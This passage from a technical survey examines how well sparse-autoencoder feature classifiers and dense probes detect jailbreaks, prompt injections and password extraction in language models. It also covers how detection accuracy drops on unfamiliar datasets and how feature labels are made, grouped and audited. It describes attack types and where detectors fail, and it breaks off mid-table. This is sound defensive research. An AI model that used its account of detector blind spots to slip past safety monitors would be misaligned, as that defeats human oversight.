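Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained classifiers on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B to recognise harmful intent, whether or not the model would have complied. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The researchers added one of four jailbreaks, such as a role-play template, to some harmful prompts. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for instance by asking how many words a dangerous request contained. They deliberately drew the 3,850 prompts of the out-of-distribution test set from other sources, and used two other jailbreaks and two other ways of making harmless prompts look harmful.

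The dense probe scored 1.0 on training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. A single feature could not fit the training data. A classifier using about 20 features fitted it and did nearly as well as the dense probe on validation prompts, but distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues had expected the 20-feature classifier to generalize better, because its few meaningful inputs would lead it to ignore accidental patterns that a dense probe, with thousands of inputs, could pick up.

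The dense probe scored 0.999, so features could only have matched it or done worse in this experiment. Before the final runs, Smith and colleagues had also used SAE features to find and remove formatting differences between HarmBench and Alpaca. Without that cleaning, the dense probe would probably have learned some of those differences and done worse on new sources.

Probes trained on raw activations don't always transfer well. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) compares them with probes trained on SAE features. Both kinds predict whether a question is answerable, and were trained on one dataset and tested on four others. The raw-activation probes did better on the training domain, but on the other datasets both kinds varied widely and neither was reliably better.

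### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

Fomin systematically tested detection on prompts from unfamiliar sources. His 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password from a system prompt, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the model processes, such as an email or tool output. The harmless prompts include ordinary instructions and the Enron email archive. Fomin merged two password datasets, which left 17 datasets for testing, of which six are entirely malicious, five entirely harmless and six mixed.

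Every prompt in the Enron archive is harmless, so a classifier that recognises the layout of an Enron email can label all of them correctly without learning anything about attacks. Such a classifier scores well on these emails in cross-validation because they appear in both the training and the test parts. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing prevents this by keeping the whole test dataset out of training. Fomin trained a classifier on 16 datasets, tested it on the seventeenth, and repeated this until each dataset had been the test set once. He then pooled the scores and computed one AUC over all 105,034 prompts.

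On Llama-3.1-8B, the dense probe's AUC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 under LODO. On the password-extraction set, accuracy was 99.5% when the training data included prompts from the same source and 79.4% when it did not. For Gemma-3-27B and two small Qwen models, AUC also exceeded 0.99 in cross-validation and fell to between 0.829 and 0.920 under LODO. LODO can still overestimate a classifier's performance if two datasets resemble each other. When Fomin held out both collections of plain harmful requests together, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. LODO also doesn't measure how well a classifier handles an attacker who studies it and adapts.

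The feature classifier on Llama-3.1-8B used an SAE with 131,072 features and reached a pooled AUC of 0.838 under LODO, against 0.912 for the dense probe. The accuracies on individual datasets, at a threshold of 0.5, look less one-sided:

| Held-out dataset | Content | Prompts | Dense probe | Feature classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | Instructions hidden in emails, code and tables | 15,000 | 63.1% | 26.1% |
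| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 10,114 | 79.4% | 65.2% |
| LLMail | Instructions hidden in emails | 9,998 | 71.4% | 58.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and hijacked instructions, half harmless | 10,000 | 69.1% | 76.6% |
| WildJailbreak | Jailbreaks, mostly role-play | 2,210 | 78.6% | 80.7% |
| Enron | Ordinary emails | 10,000 | 82.6% | 85.7% |
| All 17 datasets | Weighted by size | 105,034 | 81.8% | 74.5% |

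Features were more accurate than raw activations on nine of the 17 datasets. BIPIA, the largest, alone accounts for about 5.3 of the 7.3 percentage points between the two averages. An operator worried about role-play jailbreaks would draw a different conclusion from this table than one guarding an email assistant.

The dense probe used layer 31, while the SAE used layer 27, the deepest layer with a public SAE for this model. A dense probe on layer 27 reached 82.3%, so the difference in layers does not explain the loss. The choice of token may explain some of it. Fomin took activations at the end of the user's message, where dense probes were most accurate overall. Feature classifiers did better at the last token of the formatted prompt, with a mean AUC on the mixed datasets of 0.904, compared with 0.867 at the end of the user's message.

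On Gemma-3-27B the order reversed. The feature classifier reached a weighted accuracy of 76.2% under LODO, and the dense probe reached 68.3%. Fomin concludes that the advantage of raw activations depends on the model. However, the dense probe's AUC was slightly higher on Gemma than on Llama (0.920 against 0.912), even though its accuracy was more than 13 points lower. The probe ranks Gemma prompts well but misclassifies almost a third of them, so its threshold is probably in the wrong place, an error an engineer can fix by moving it. Fomin reports only accuracy for the features' advantage on Gemma, so it may come from a better-placed threshold rather than a better ranking.

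In a partial run on Llama-3.3-70B, the dense probe averaged 83.0% and the classifier using features from the same layer averaged 81.2%. Here too, the averages mask large differences. On injections hidden in tool outputs, the feature classifier caught every attack, while the dense probe caught 28.7%.

Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor, which matters more for his comparisons with other companies' guard models than for his comparison of features with raw activations. With its threshold at 0.9, his dense probe caught 59.5% of jailbreaks and flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts, while Llama Guard caught 28.9% and flagged 3.0%. Llama Guard did better on plain harmful requests, which its developers trained it to catch, detecting 97.4% of them compared with the probe's 64.7%.

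### SAEGuardBench

The most negative results come from *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (2026), a preprint by a single author, Md A Rahman of Texas Tech University. His benchmark, SAEGuardBench, compares eight detection methods on six datasets and four models. Features lost on every model:

| Model | AUC, raw activations | AUC, features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.949 | 0.712 | −0.237 |
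| Gemma-3-4B | 0.922 | 0.709 | −0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.477 | −0.391 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.000 | 0.949 | −0.051 |

Rahman reports that the loss persists across layers, with wider SAEs and with nonlinear classifiers.

The value of 0.477 for Llama-3.1-8B is slightly worse than guessing, whereas Fomin got 0.838 from features of the same model on datasets that his classifier had never seen. One possible explanation is that a rule learned from one dataset reversed on others, which could bring an average over several datasets just below 0.5. Another is a technical fault, such as running the SAE on activations from the wrong layer or at the wrong scale, which would produce features that carry almost no information. Until the cause is known, the loss of 0.391 is weak evidence about SAEs. The losses for the other three models are between 0.051 and 0.237.

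Rahman's perfect score for raw activations on Llama-3.3-70B is also somewhat suspect. Fomin's dense probe reached only 0.910 on that model under LODO, so Rahman's test of the model was probably much easier.

### A deployed detector of personal data

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a feature classifier that has gone into production. It finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. The report is the vendor's own, and nobody else can inspect the data.

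Goodfire trained an SAE with 32,768 features for Llama-3.1-8B on English and Japanese text, then trained classifiers to label each token. It could not train the classifiers on real messages for privacy reasons, so it used only synthetic examples. The classifiers therefore had to generalize from synthetic text to real users' messages.

On Rakuten's real messages, the feature classifier found more of the personal data than any probe on raw activations, including attention probes, and lost less accuracy when moved from synthetic text to real messages. In Goodfire's experiments, raw activations did better only on English-only data. DeBERTa, a small fine-tuned text classifier, did as well as the feature classifier when only exact matches counted and better when partial matches also counted. Goodfire prefers features for their flexibility, since an operator can add more classifiers to the same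 SAE at little cost. It also estimates that the detector costs 10 to 500 times less than using a large language model for a comparable job.

Goodfire was surprised by the result and suggests several reasons for it. The shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than in earlier studies. Its SAE has only eight times as many features as the activation has coordinates, compared with 32 times in most earlier studies, and a smaller SAE may split concepts less finely. Much of the text was Japanese, which Llama-3.1-8B handles less well. The task may also favour features more than jailbreak detection does, because a phone number occupies a few tokens and has a recognisable form, while harmful intent may depend on a whole conversation.

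### Whether reconstruction discards the evidence

Rahman traces the loss to the SAE's training objective. The SAE is trained to minimise squared error, so it can drop a direction along which activations vary little without adding much error, even if that direction perfectly separates harmful from harmless prompts.

An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately and still lose the information a classifier needs. Suppose an activation has two coordinates: one for the topic, with a typical size of 10, and one that is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. An SAE that reproduces only the topic still captures 100 of the 101 units of squared length in a harmful activation, or 99%. Each time a feature for the second coordinate fired, it would reduce the squared error by 1 but add λ to the sparsity penalty. If λ is 2, the training loss is lower without that feature, and a classifier on the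 remaining features has no signal for detecting harmful prompts.

As evidence, Rahman applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to the part of activation space that separates safe from unsafe prompts. The second component accounted for 13% of the variance in the SAE's reconstruction and 58% of the variance in the error term. These percentages are of different totals, and the error term's total is usually smaller. If the reconstruction had 90 units of variance and the error term had 10, the component would account for 11.7 units in the reconstruction and 5.8 in the error term, so the reconstruction would retain about two-thirds of the component's variance.

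Smith and colleagues ran a more direct test. They trained a dense probe on the reconstruction ĥ, which contains only what the SAE kept. The probe's AUC was 0.0018 lower than that of a probe on h for new prompts of the familiar kind and 0.048 lower for unfamiliar jailbreaks. The SAE had therefore kept enough to recognise familiar attacks almost perfectly, and what it had dropped mattered mainly for unfamiliar ones. This supports Rahman's explanation, though the loss is much smaller than most of those in his table.

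Results from Kantamneni and colleagues also fit this explanation. SAEs that allow more active features per token drop less of the activation, and they produced better classifiers, while the total number of features made little difference. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is for other tasks.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained a classifier on the error term ε alone and found it about as accurate as one trained on features or on raw activations. Since the features did equally well without ε, much of the evidence must have been in both. Finding a harm signal in ε therefore does not prove that the features lack it. Bricken and colleagues suggest that this happens because an L1 penalty in SAE training makes feature values too small, and the shortfall ends up in ε. If a feature should be 5 and the SAE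 gives it 4, ε contains 1 unit of the same direction.

When a classifier does better on features than on raw activations, it must be because the features make the information easier to use. The encoder computes z from h, so z cannot contain any information that h lacks. An SAE sets small values to zero, so a linear classifier on features can ignore a concept until it passes a certain strength, which a linear classifier on h cannot do. Features can also make learning easier for methods that test one input at a time. Bricken and colleagues' decision trees, for example, did better on features than on raw activations. An SAE can therefore help even though it discards some of the evidence, if what remains is easier to use and the discarded part matters little for the task.

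Losses can also have other causes. Fomin's comparison includes a small neural network, apparently trained on raw activations, which reached only 0.841 under LODO, about the same as the feature classifier. If it did use raw activations, it lost as much as the classifier limited to features, and overfitting to the training datasets could explain both losses. Smith and colleagues suggest that "harmful intent", as their datasets define it, may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. A short list of features would then detect it poorly even if the SAE were perfect.

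Low variance is therefore a plausible cause of part of the loss, and Smith and colleagues' 0.048 is the cleanest measure of it for jailbreaks. Low variance does not explain why the loss differs so much between models and datasets.

### Ways to recover accuracy

The most obvious remedy is to add back the information the SAE left out. Rahman combined the features with the raw activations and recovered between 88% and 106% of the dense probe's performance. This is unsurprising, since the classifier's input then included everything the dense probe received. But as with Bricken and colleagues' error-term input, part of the classifier's decision then depends on input that people can't interpret, and that part may be larger when the remedy improves performance more.

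Another approach is to train the SAE on text closer to the task. Anthropic's 0.96 on translated and encoded prompts came from an SAE whose training text was 90% biology. Smith and colleagues trained their SAEs further on chat conversations, which closed about half the gap to the dense probe and reduced the loss from reconstruction on unfamiliar jailbreaks from 0.048 to 0.039. Training new SAEs entirely on chat gave no clear further gain, so they recommend adapting an existing SAE, which takes less compute. Adding the classifier's own training prompts to the SAE's training text made no significant difference.

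Malandri and colleagues, whose paper will appear in the Findings of EMNLP 2026, recovered accuracy by training the SAE together with the classifier. On ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements, the AUC for features from layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.830 to 0.916, about the same as the dense probe's 0.913. For sentiment classification on the same layer, it rose from 0.712 to 0.879, compared with 0.888 for the dense probe. On layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, the original SAE already scored slightly higher than the dense probe on toxicity (0.813 compared with 0.806), and the additional training raised its AUC to 0.867.

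The additional training used 100,000 labelled examples to adjust the SAE's encoder, which makes the encoder part of a nonlinear classifier. Beating a linear probe is therefore less impressive, and a small neural network trained on the same examples would be a fairer comparison. The reported scores are for toxicity and sentiment, on test prompts of the same kind as the training prompts. Smith and colleagues' features also scored almost perfectly on that kind of test, and fell behind only on new jailbreaks.

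## Naming and grouping features

An auditor can use a feature only after someone has worked out what it responds to. Reading examples by hand is practical for a few dozen features, but a released SAE may have 100,000 or more, so researchers have language models write most of the labels. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that its software could label 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for about $1,300 using the open-weight model Llama 3.1, or $8,500 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

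### How automated labelling works

To name features, a program runs the language model and the SAE over a large body of text, records every feature's value on every token, and saves short passages in which each feature fired. It then gives a feature's passages and values to a second language model, the explainer, and asks for a short description. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), Google DeepMind used Gemini Flash as the explainer and converted the feature values to whole numbers from 0 to 10 to make them easier to read.

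The description still needs testing on passages that the explainer has not seen. In a simulation test, a language model reads the label and a new passage and predicts the feature's value on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true values a_t and the predicted values p_t, where ā and p̄ are their averages:

r = Σ (a_t − ā)(p_t − p̄) / √( Σ (a_t − ā)² · Σ (p_t − p̄)² )

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the true values, and 0 means they are unrelated. Two other tests take less compute and use yes-or-no answers. In detection, the model judges whether a passage contains anything that fits the label. In fuzzing, the model judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the label.

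Large values affect a correlation more than small ones. Suppose a feature has the values 10, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 and 0 on eight tokens, and a model using the feature's label predicts 10 on the first token and 0 on the rest. The predictions miss three of the four tokens on which the feature fires, but their correlation with the actual values is still 0.90.

### Labels that fit only the strongest examples

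*Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) labels safety-related features of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba. The label of one feature at layer 17 is about Chinese pornography sites. Its full description covers numerals common in the names of such sites, such as 888 and 69, phrases such as "online viewing", and the structure of video addresses, but also strings from ordinary programming code. If the ten strongest examples had all been addresses of pornography sites, an explainer that saw only those would probably have written "Chinese pornography sites", and a test on similar examples would have confirmed it. A classifier with a large weight on this feature could flag harmless code, and that label would lead the auditor to look for pornography.

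Randomly chosen harmless passages are unlikely to expose the mistake, because few of them contain anything like a web address. Weng and colleagues instead used near-misses, asking the chat model about the main function of 20 real pornography sites, 20 invented addresses in the same style and 20 ordinary sites. They ran each address 50 times. A layer-26 feature with a label about adult content responded to the real sites and hardly at all to the invented or ordinary ones. The layer-17 feature and another at the same layer responded to the pattern of the address. Without the invented sites, all three features would have looked like detectors of pornography sites.

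Even the layer-26 feature does not cover everything its label suggests. All three features stayed close to zero on onlyfans.com, although the chat model confidently classified it as an adult site.

Delisle and Tan included both kinds of check in their labelling. Their explainer is given up to ten of the strongest examples, plus five from each quarter of the feature's range of non-zero values, so weak activations can influence the label. The test passages come from different articles but cover the same four quarters. Half of the basic test is random passages in which the feature is inactive. A harder version uses passages in which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar decoder direction fires. They also had two language models test each other's labels.

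Near-misses matter because explainers tend to write labels that are too broad. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* also tries to correct this by testing labels on sentences similar to those that activate the feature. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives the example of a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but for which the label "stop" gets a high score. The label has good recall because it covers every case where the unit fires, but poor precision because it also covers many where the unit doesn't. The paper warns that this problem becomes more serious in larger SAEs, whose features are more specific.

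A label can also fail when new text written to match it doesn't activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tested this with labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features. One label described instructions for web development, but texts written from it did not activate the feature. Another feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but fired on the word "Hates" in film titles. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found eight features with label scores above 0.9 that fired on none of the newly generated passages. The test may be at fault for three of them, because the generated passages began with the words meant to activate the feature.

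An auditor can supplement the usual score with a quick test on generated text. If a feature's label is "requests for malware", the auditor can write twenty such requests in different styles and twenty ordinary programming questions, then compare the feature's activations on the two sets. A feature that passes may still be responding to a telltale word rather than the concept, a risk that *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) describes for features that supposedly track reasoning.

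### Good scores without reading the label

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, shows that the way a program prepares test passages can reveal the answers. He examined Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. Passages in which a feature fires are 17 tokens long and centred on the token where it fires most strongly, so the ninth token is almost always marked, whereas it almost never is in passages where the feature is inactive. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked reaches a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on active and inactive passages) of 0.979 without using the label or the text. The language models that read the labels reached 0.838.

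Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the marks in the inactive passages were instead at random positions, the same rule would score 0.880. A rule that only counts the marks scores 0.969 and doesn't depend on that reconstruction.

The language models don't seem to have used the shortcut much. They rarely followed the position of the mark when it pointed to the wrong answer, though this happened in only 16 passages for each model. Chen's result shows that 0.84 on this test is weak evidence that the labels are good, but it does not show that they are bad. He recommends reporting the score of the best rule that ignores the label, and the model's score when the labels are shuffled among features. On passages cut at random points, the commercial model Jev had a simulation score of 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. An auditor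 can repeat the shuffling test on any set of labels, and a small gap between the two scores would be a good reason not to trust the labels.

### Safe-SAIL

Weng and colleagues wanted labels for features in four domains: pornography, politics, violence and terror. They had to choose an SAE before paying for labels, and a general measure of reconstruction was a poor guide. They trained six SAEs at layer 17, each with 20,480 features, and varied k, the number of features active on each token. Five were trained on the output of the layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately, and one on the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to.

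| Activations | k | Reconstruction error | Safety features found | Average label score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 20 | 0.0346 | 366 | 0.367 |
| MLP output | 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 | 0.294 |
| MLP output | 500 | 0.0125 | 775 | 0.308 |
| MLP output | 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 | 0.378 |
| MLP output | 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 | – |
| Residual stream | 200 | 0.0858 | 505 | 0.341 |

Neither reconstruction quality nor the average label score identifies the most useful SAE. The SAE with k = 2,000 reconstructs the MLP output almost perfectly, but none of its features passed as safety-related. With so many features active at once, each can respond to many different things. The average label score is highest at k = 1,000, where only 264 features remained to be labelled, and these tended to capture a topic in general terms.

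To find safety features, Weng and colleagues built 10,000 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair contains a concept, and a language model rewrote the other to remove it while keeping everything else as similar as possible. In one pair, "terrorist organizations" have occupied a military camp in a shooting game, and in its twin "enemy forces" have. If a feature fires on n_C of the n original prompts and on n_D of the rewritten ones, then:

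precision = n_C / (n_C + n_D)

recall = n_C / n

A feature had to have a precision above 0.75 and a recall above 0.2. For instance, a feature that fires on 30 of 100 original prompts and 6 of the rewritten ones has a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.30, so it passes. The low recall threshold allows features for narrow subtopics to pass.

However, some minimum recall is necessary. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) ranked features by how much more strongly they fired on prompts that a model refused than on harmless ones, averaging only over prompts on which the feature was active. The top 50 features were all useless because each had very high values but fired on only one to three refused prompts, too few to connect it with anything.

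The paired prompts also have weaknesses. The rewriting model often changed more than the concept. In one violent news report it changed a fatal police shooting to an injury, and a knife attack to a "physical altercation", so a feature for knives and a feature for deaths would both count as features for criminal offences. Precision here compares each prompt only with its twin, so a feature could pass and still fire on a lot of unrelated text.

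The explainer then saw examples from each level of activation, taken from 200,000 texts of which a quarter were risky. The choice of explainer made a large difference:

| Explainer | Average label score | Labels scoring above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.325 | 80.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.286 | 71.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.186 | 43.1% |

These are simulation scores, and Weng and colleagues treat labels above 0.2 as interpretable. That threshold is lenient, because a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation in a feature's values. A correlation of 0.325 accounts for about 11%. A label with a low score may still be correct, because it may describe where a feature fires without predicting how strongly. But even with the best explainer, about a fifth of the labels scored below 0.2.

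Scoring takes a lot of compute because a reasoning model has to predict a number for every token. Weng and colleagues instead divided each prompt into eight segments and asked the model only whether the feature fired in each one, which cut the tokens it generated by about 55%. On 1,058 features from layer 17, the scores from the two methods correlated at 0.8. The segment scores are good enough for comparing SAEs or explainers across a thousand features. For a single feature, the two scores can differ noticeably, so an auditor who is about to change a classifier because of one label should use the token-level test.

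The finished collection has labels for 1,758 features from layers 0, 8, 17, 26 and 35, and 309 of these features concern pornography. Many labels describe narrow subjects, including site addresses, content tags, film titles and slang for sex workers. The collection covers topics but not attack methods, so an auditor of a jailbreak classifier would also need labels for role-play, encoded text and instructions to ignore earlier rules.

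### Feature splitting and absorption

Because 309 features relate to pornography, a list of individual features can hide what a classifier relies on. If 100 of these pornography features each add 0.03 to a classifier's score, none will stand out, although together they add 3.0. An auditor therefore has to group related features before adding up their contributions.

One reason for the large number is feature splitting, in which a concept that has one feature in a small SAE has two or more in a larger one. A small SAE might have a single feature for weapons, while a larger one might have separate features for grenades, rifles and knives. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured splitting in features for the first letter of a word by training a classifier on the single best feature for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. Adding the second feature barely changed F1 for N but raised it sharply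 for L, which means the SAE had split the concept for L. Splitting was more common in SAEs with fewer active features per token.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. Here the SAE still has a general feature, but that feature stops firing on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific feature has taken over its role. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose "weapon" has the direction (1, 0) and whatever distinguishes grenades from other weapons has the direction (0, 1). The activation for a prompt about grenades is then (1, 1). An SAE can rebuild it with two features at a penalty of 2λ:

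(1, 1) = 1 · (1, 0) + 1 · (0, 1)

But if the grenade feature's own decoder direction is (0.71, 0.71), it can rebuild the activation alone:

(1, 1) ≈ 1.41 · (0.71, 0.71)

The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is only λ, so training favours the second solution. The weapons feature now fires on rifles and knives but stays at zero on grenades.

The weapons feature's strongest examples would not reveal the gap. An auditor who finds the feature inactive on a missed jailbreak about grenades might conclude that the language model had failed to recognise a weapon, when the information is in another feature. *A is for Absorption* found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs for attention outputs preserved the language model's performance less reliably with 65,000 features than with 16,000. The paper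 suggests splitting and absorption as a possible reason but does not test this.

### Three ways to group features

An auditor can group features by similar labels or shared policy category, by similar decoder directions, or by whether they fire together. These three methods can group the same features differently. To continue the example, suppose that a third coordinate marks what is distinctive about rifles, and that the rifle feature has absorbed "weapon" in the same way. Suppose also that a feature for fictional stories points in an unrelated direction, and that the text used for grouping consists of jailbreaks that place harmful requests inside stories.

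| Pair of features | Same policy category | Cosine similarity of decoder directions | Fire on the same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and grenades | Yes | 0.71 | Never |
| Grenades and rifles | Yes | 0.50 | Rarely |
| Grenades and fictional stories | No | 0 | Often |

#### By label and policy category

Grouping features by their labels is the easiest method to explain to someone who has to approve a change to a classifier, and it brings together features that have split. However, it depends on how the labels are worded, and different features often get the same label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that human experts had labelled in two language models. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The experts labelled 101 features "plural nouns",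 but their notes show that some of these fired in algebra, some in scientific text and others in several languages. On average, someone who knew only a feature's label would still be choosing among about seven features.

The 82.1% figure probably overstates the problem for a jailbreak classifier. The collection combines two models and many layers, and over half of the repeated labels appear at more than one layer, whereas most feature classifiers use a single layer. Many of the features also concern the same few points of grammar, and most labels are three words or fewer. McCann expects labels written by language models to be worse, but didn't test any. The long descriptions in *Safe-SAIL* would rarely match word for word, though they might become just as vague if shortened to policy categories.

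Detection scores can't reveal this problem, because the label "plural nouns" may correctly predict when each of the 101 features fires. McCann proposes testing labels on pairs of features, f and g, that often fire on the same texts. A language model reads f's label and two texts, one that activates only f and one that activates only g, and must score the first higher. If the label fits both features equally well, the model will do this about half the time. The test needs roughly 32 times as many calls to a language model as ordinary detection, so it makes sense only for the features that matter most to a classifier.

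Policy categories can also be too coarse. "Violence" would include both a feature for bomb-making instructions and one for news reports of bombings. If the classifier wrongly relies on the news feature, the category's total will not show it.

#### By decoder direction

The cosine similarity of two decoder directions of length 1 is d_i · d_j, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Computing it requires no text or labels. It is also easy to interpret for a dense probe, because features that point the same way change the probe's score by the same amount per unit of activation. Cosine similarity can also detect absorption. In the example, the grenade feature has a similarity of 0.71 with the weapons feature because it absorbed part of that feature's direction.

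*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared features from two SAEs for GPT-2, one twice the size of the other. When the similarity between two features' decoder directions was above 0.5, it predicted the similarity of their activations well, with an R² of 0.87. Decoder similarity is therefore a good way to find near-duplicates, but it may be less useful for finding broader families. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which applied SAEs to text embeddings, found no meaningful clusters among the decoder directions, but a graph of which features fired together had a clear structure.

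The groups also depend on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.6, grenades and rifles both match weapons but do not match each other. An algorithm that follows chains of matches will put all three in one group. With thousands of features, these chains can link features that have little in common. A stricter algorithm will separate grenades from rifles.

#### By firing together

Jaccard similarity is a common measure of how often two features fire together. It is the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one does. If both fire on 40 tokens and at least one fires on 100, their similarity is 0.4. An auditor can count prompts instead of tokens, which gives higher values for features that respond to different words in the same kind of request.

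This method finds features that fire on the same kind of text, including some whose labels suggest no connection. But *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) points out that features often co-occur because a text mixes several concepts or because two concepts are strongly correlated. In the example, grenades and fiction are grouped together only because the jailbreaks were framed as stories. An auditor who wants to know whether the classifier penalises fiction needs those two features in separate groups. The method also misses absorption completely, because the general feature is inactive exactly where the specific one fires.

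A reasonable procedure is to first merge features with nearly identical decoder directions, then sort the merged features into categories by label, and use co-firing mainly to find pairs that need a closer look. Co-firing should be measured on text that includes harmless prompts, so that some of the fiction in it doesn't mention grenades.

### LLMSymGuard's 134 features

Aswal and Hudelot started with the 8,192 features in *LLMSymGuard*'s SAE and discarded those whose average value over all tokens was 0.005 or less, which left 473. For each remaining feature, they took the 100 tokens on which it fired most strongly and measured how varied and how long the tokens were, and how many were common words such as "the". The features formed two clusters on these measures, and GPT-4.1 largely agreed with the division when it read the tokens. It classed 339 features as junk and the other 134, which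 the written rules use, as rich. One junk feature fired on the word "here" in an opening sentence that Aswal and Hudelot had added to every prompt.

To assign the 134 rich features to categories, they took the ten strongest activations of each, found the prompts they came from, and looked up which kinds of harm those prompts represented. A feature could belong to several categories:

| Category | Rich features | Share of the 134 |
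|---|---|---|
| Illegal and dangerous activities | 131 | 98% |
| Hate speech and discrimination | 87 | 65% |
| Privacy and data security | 74 | 55% |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 70 | 52% |
| Mental health and user safety | 34 | 25% |
| Uncategorised | 27 | 20% |

The category counts add up to 423, so the average feature belongs to about three categories. Aswal and Hudelot conclude that the features are polysemantic. They attribute the first category's count of 131 to its large number of labels, which range from murder and terrorism to gambling, alcohol abuse and climate change.

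The figure of 131 may reveal little about the features themselves. If a feature joins a category as soon as one of its ten prompts belongs there, and a share p of all prompts is in the category, then a feature that fired at random would join it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^10

With p = 0.32, this is 0.98, or 131 of the 134 features. So if about a third of the prompts concerned illegal activities, features unrelated to crime would give the same result. The share would have to be higher if several of the ten activations came from the same prompt.

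The sorting may also have removed the features most likely to represent one kind of harm. A feature that reaches 5.0 on one token in 2,000 and is otherwise zero has an average of 0.0025, so the first step would discard it. A feature that fires only on the word "anthrax" would have 100 identical tokens, so it would score as low on variety as one that fires only on "here". The rich feature that Aswal and Hudelot print in full activates strongly on words such as "market", "systems", "vulnerabilities", "instructions", "animals" and "screenplay", which are varied and meaningful but suggest no single concept.

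Appearing in the hate speech category is therefore not enough to call one of these features a "hate speech feature." The share of its firings that occur in that category must be compared with the category's share of the data. If 20% of prompts contain hate speech and 22% of a feature's firings occur in them, the feature is almost unrelated to hate speech. If 90% of its firings do, the name is plausible, provided that the feature stays inactive on harmless text about the same groups of people. Aswal and Hudelot's categories are also unsuitable for adding up contributions by group, because a feature in three categories would count three times and the category totals would add up to more than the classifier's score.

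## Finding which features drove a decision

Labels and groups show what features respond to in general. To explain why a classifier flagged a particular prompt, an auditor has to work out how much each feature changed the score on that prompt.

### Contributions in a feature classifier

In a linear feature classifier, the contribution of a feature is its term in the weighted sum that makes up the score:

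c_j = w_j z_j

Here w_j is the feature's weight and z_j is its value on the prompt after pooling over tokens. Subtracting the contribution c_j from the score gives exactly the score the prompt would have received if the feature had not fired (z_j = 0).

Zero is an odd point of comparison for a feature that fires on almost every prompt. A feature for the start of a question might have a value of about 5.0 on nearly all prompts and a weight of 0.4. It then adds 2.0 to almost every score and appears near the top of many explanations, although it does nothing to separate one prompt from another. An auditor can avoid this by measuring each feature against z̄_j, its average value on harmless prompts:

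c̃_j = w_j (z_j − z̄_j)

Because the classifier is linear, these values add up to s − s̄, where s̄ is the average score of the harmless prompts. They instead explain why this prompt scored higher than an average harmless one. The feature for the start of a question now gets a value close to zero.

In this version, a feature can contribute even when it is absent. If a feature for small talk has a weight of −0.5 and averages 1.2 on harmless prompts, it contributes −0.5 · (0 − 1.2) = +0.6 on a prompt without small talk. The simple contribution w_j z_j would be zero.

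The result also depends on which prompts are averaged. Fomin uses this formula, known as the SHAP value of a linear model, and averages over all his data, 47% of which is malicious. If a role-play feature averages 0.1 on harmless prompts and 1.5 on malicious ones, its average over that mix is about 0.76. A harmless prompt with a value of 0.8 would then get almost no contribution from role-play, even though 0.8 is eight times the harmless average. It is therefore better to average over harmless prompts when explaining a false positive.

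It helps to compare a missed jailbreak with a version of the same request that the classifier caught. Assogba and colleagues found that jailbreaks weakened all 25 features their method ranked highest for Llama-3.1-8B, and only six of them still fired on any jailbreak in the training data. A feature that doesn't fire has a contribution of zero, so only the comparison shows how much its absence lowered the score.

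### A chemistry teacher's role-play prompt

The following example uses invented numbers. A chemistry teacher writes: "Pretend you are a lab safety inspector. Explain to my class, step by step, why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia." The classifier has a constant of −2.0, and four features fire:

| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution | Average on harmless prompts | Contribution against that average |
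|---|---|---|---|---|---|
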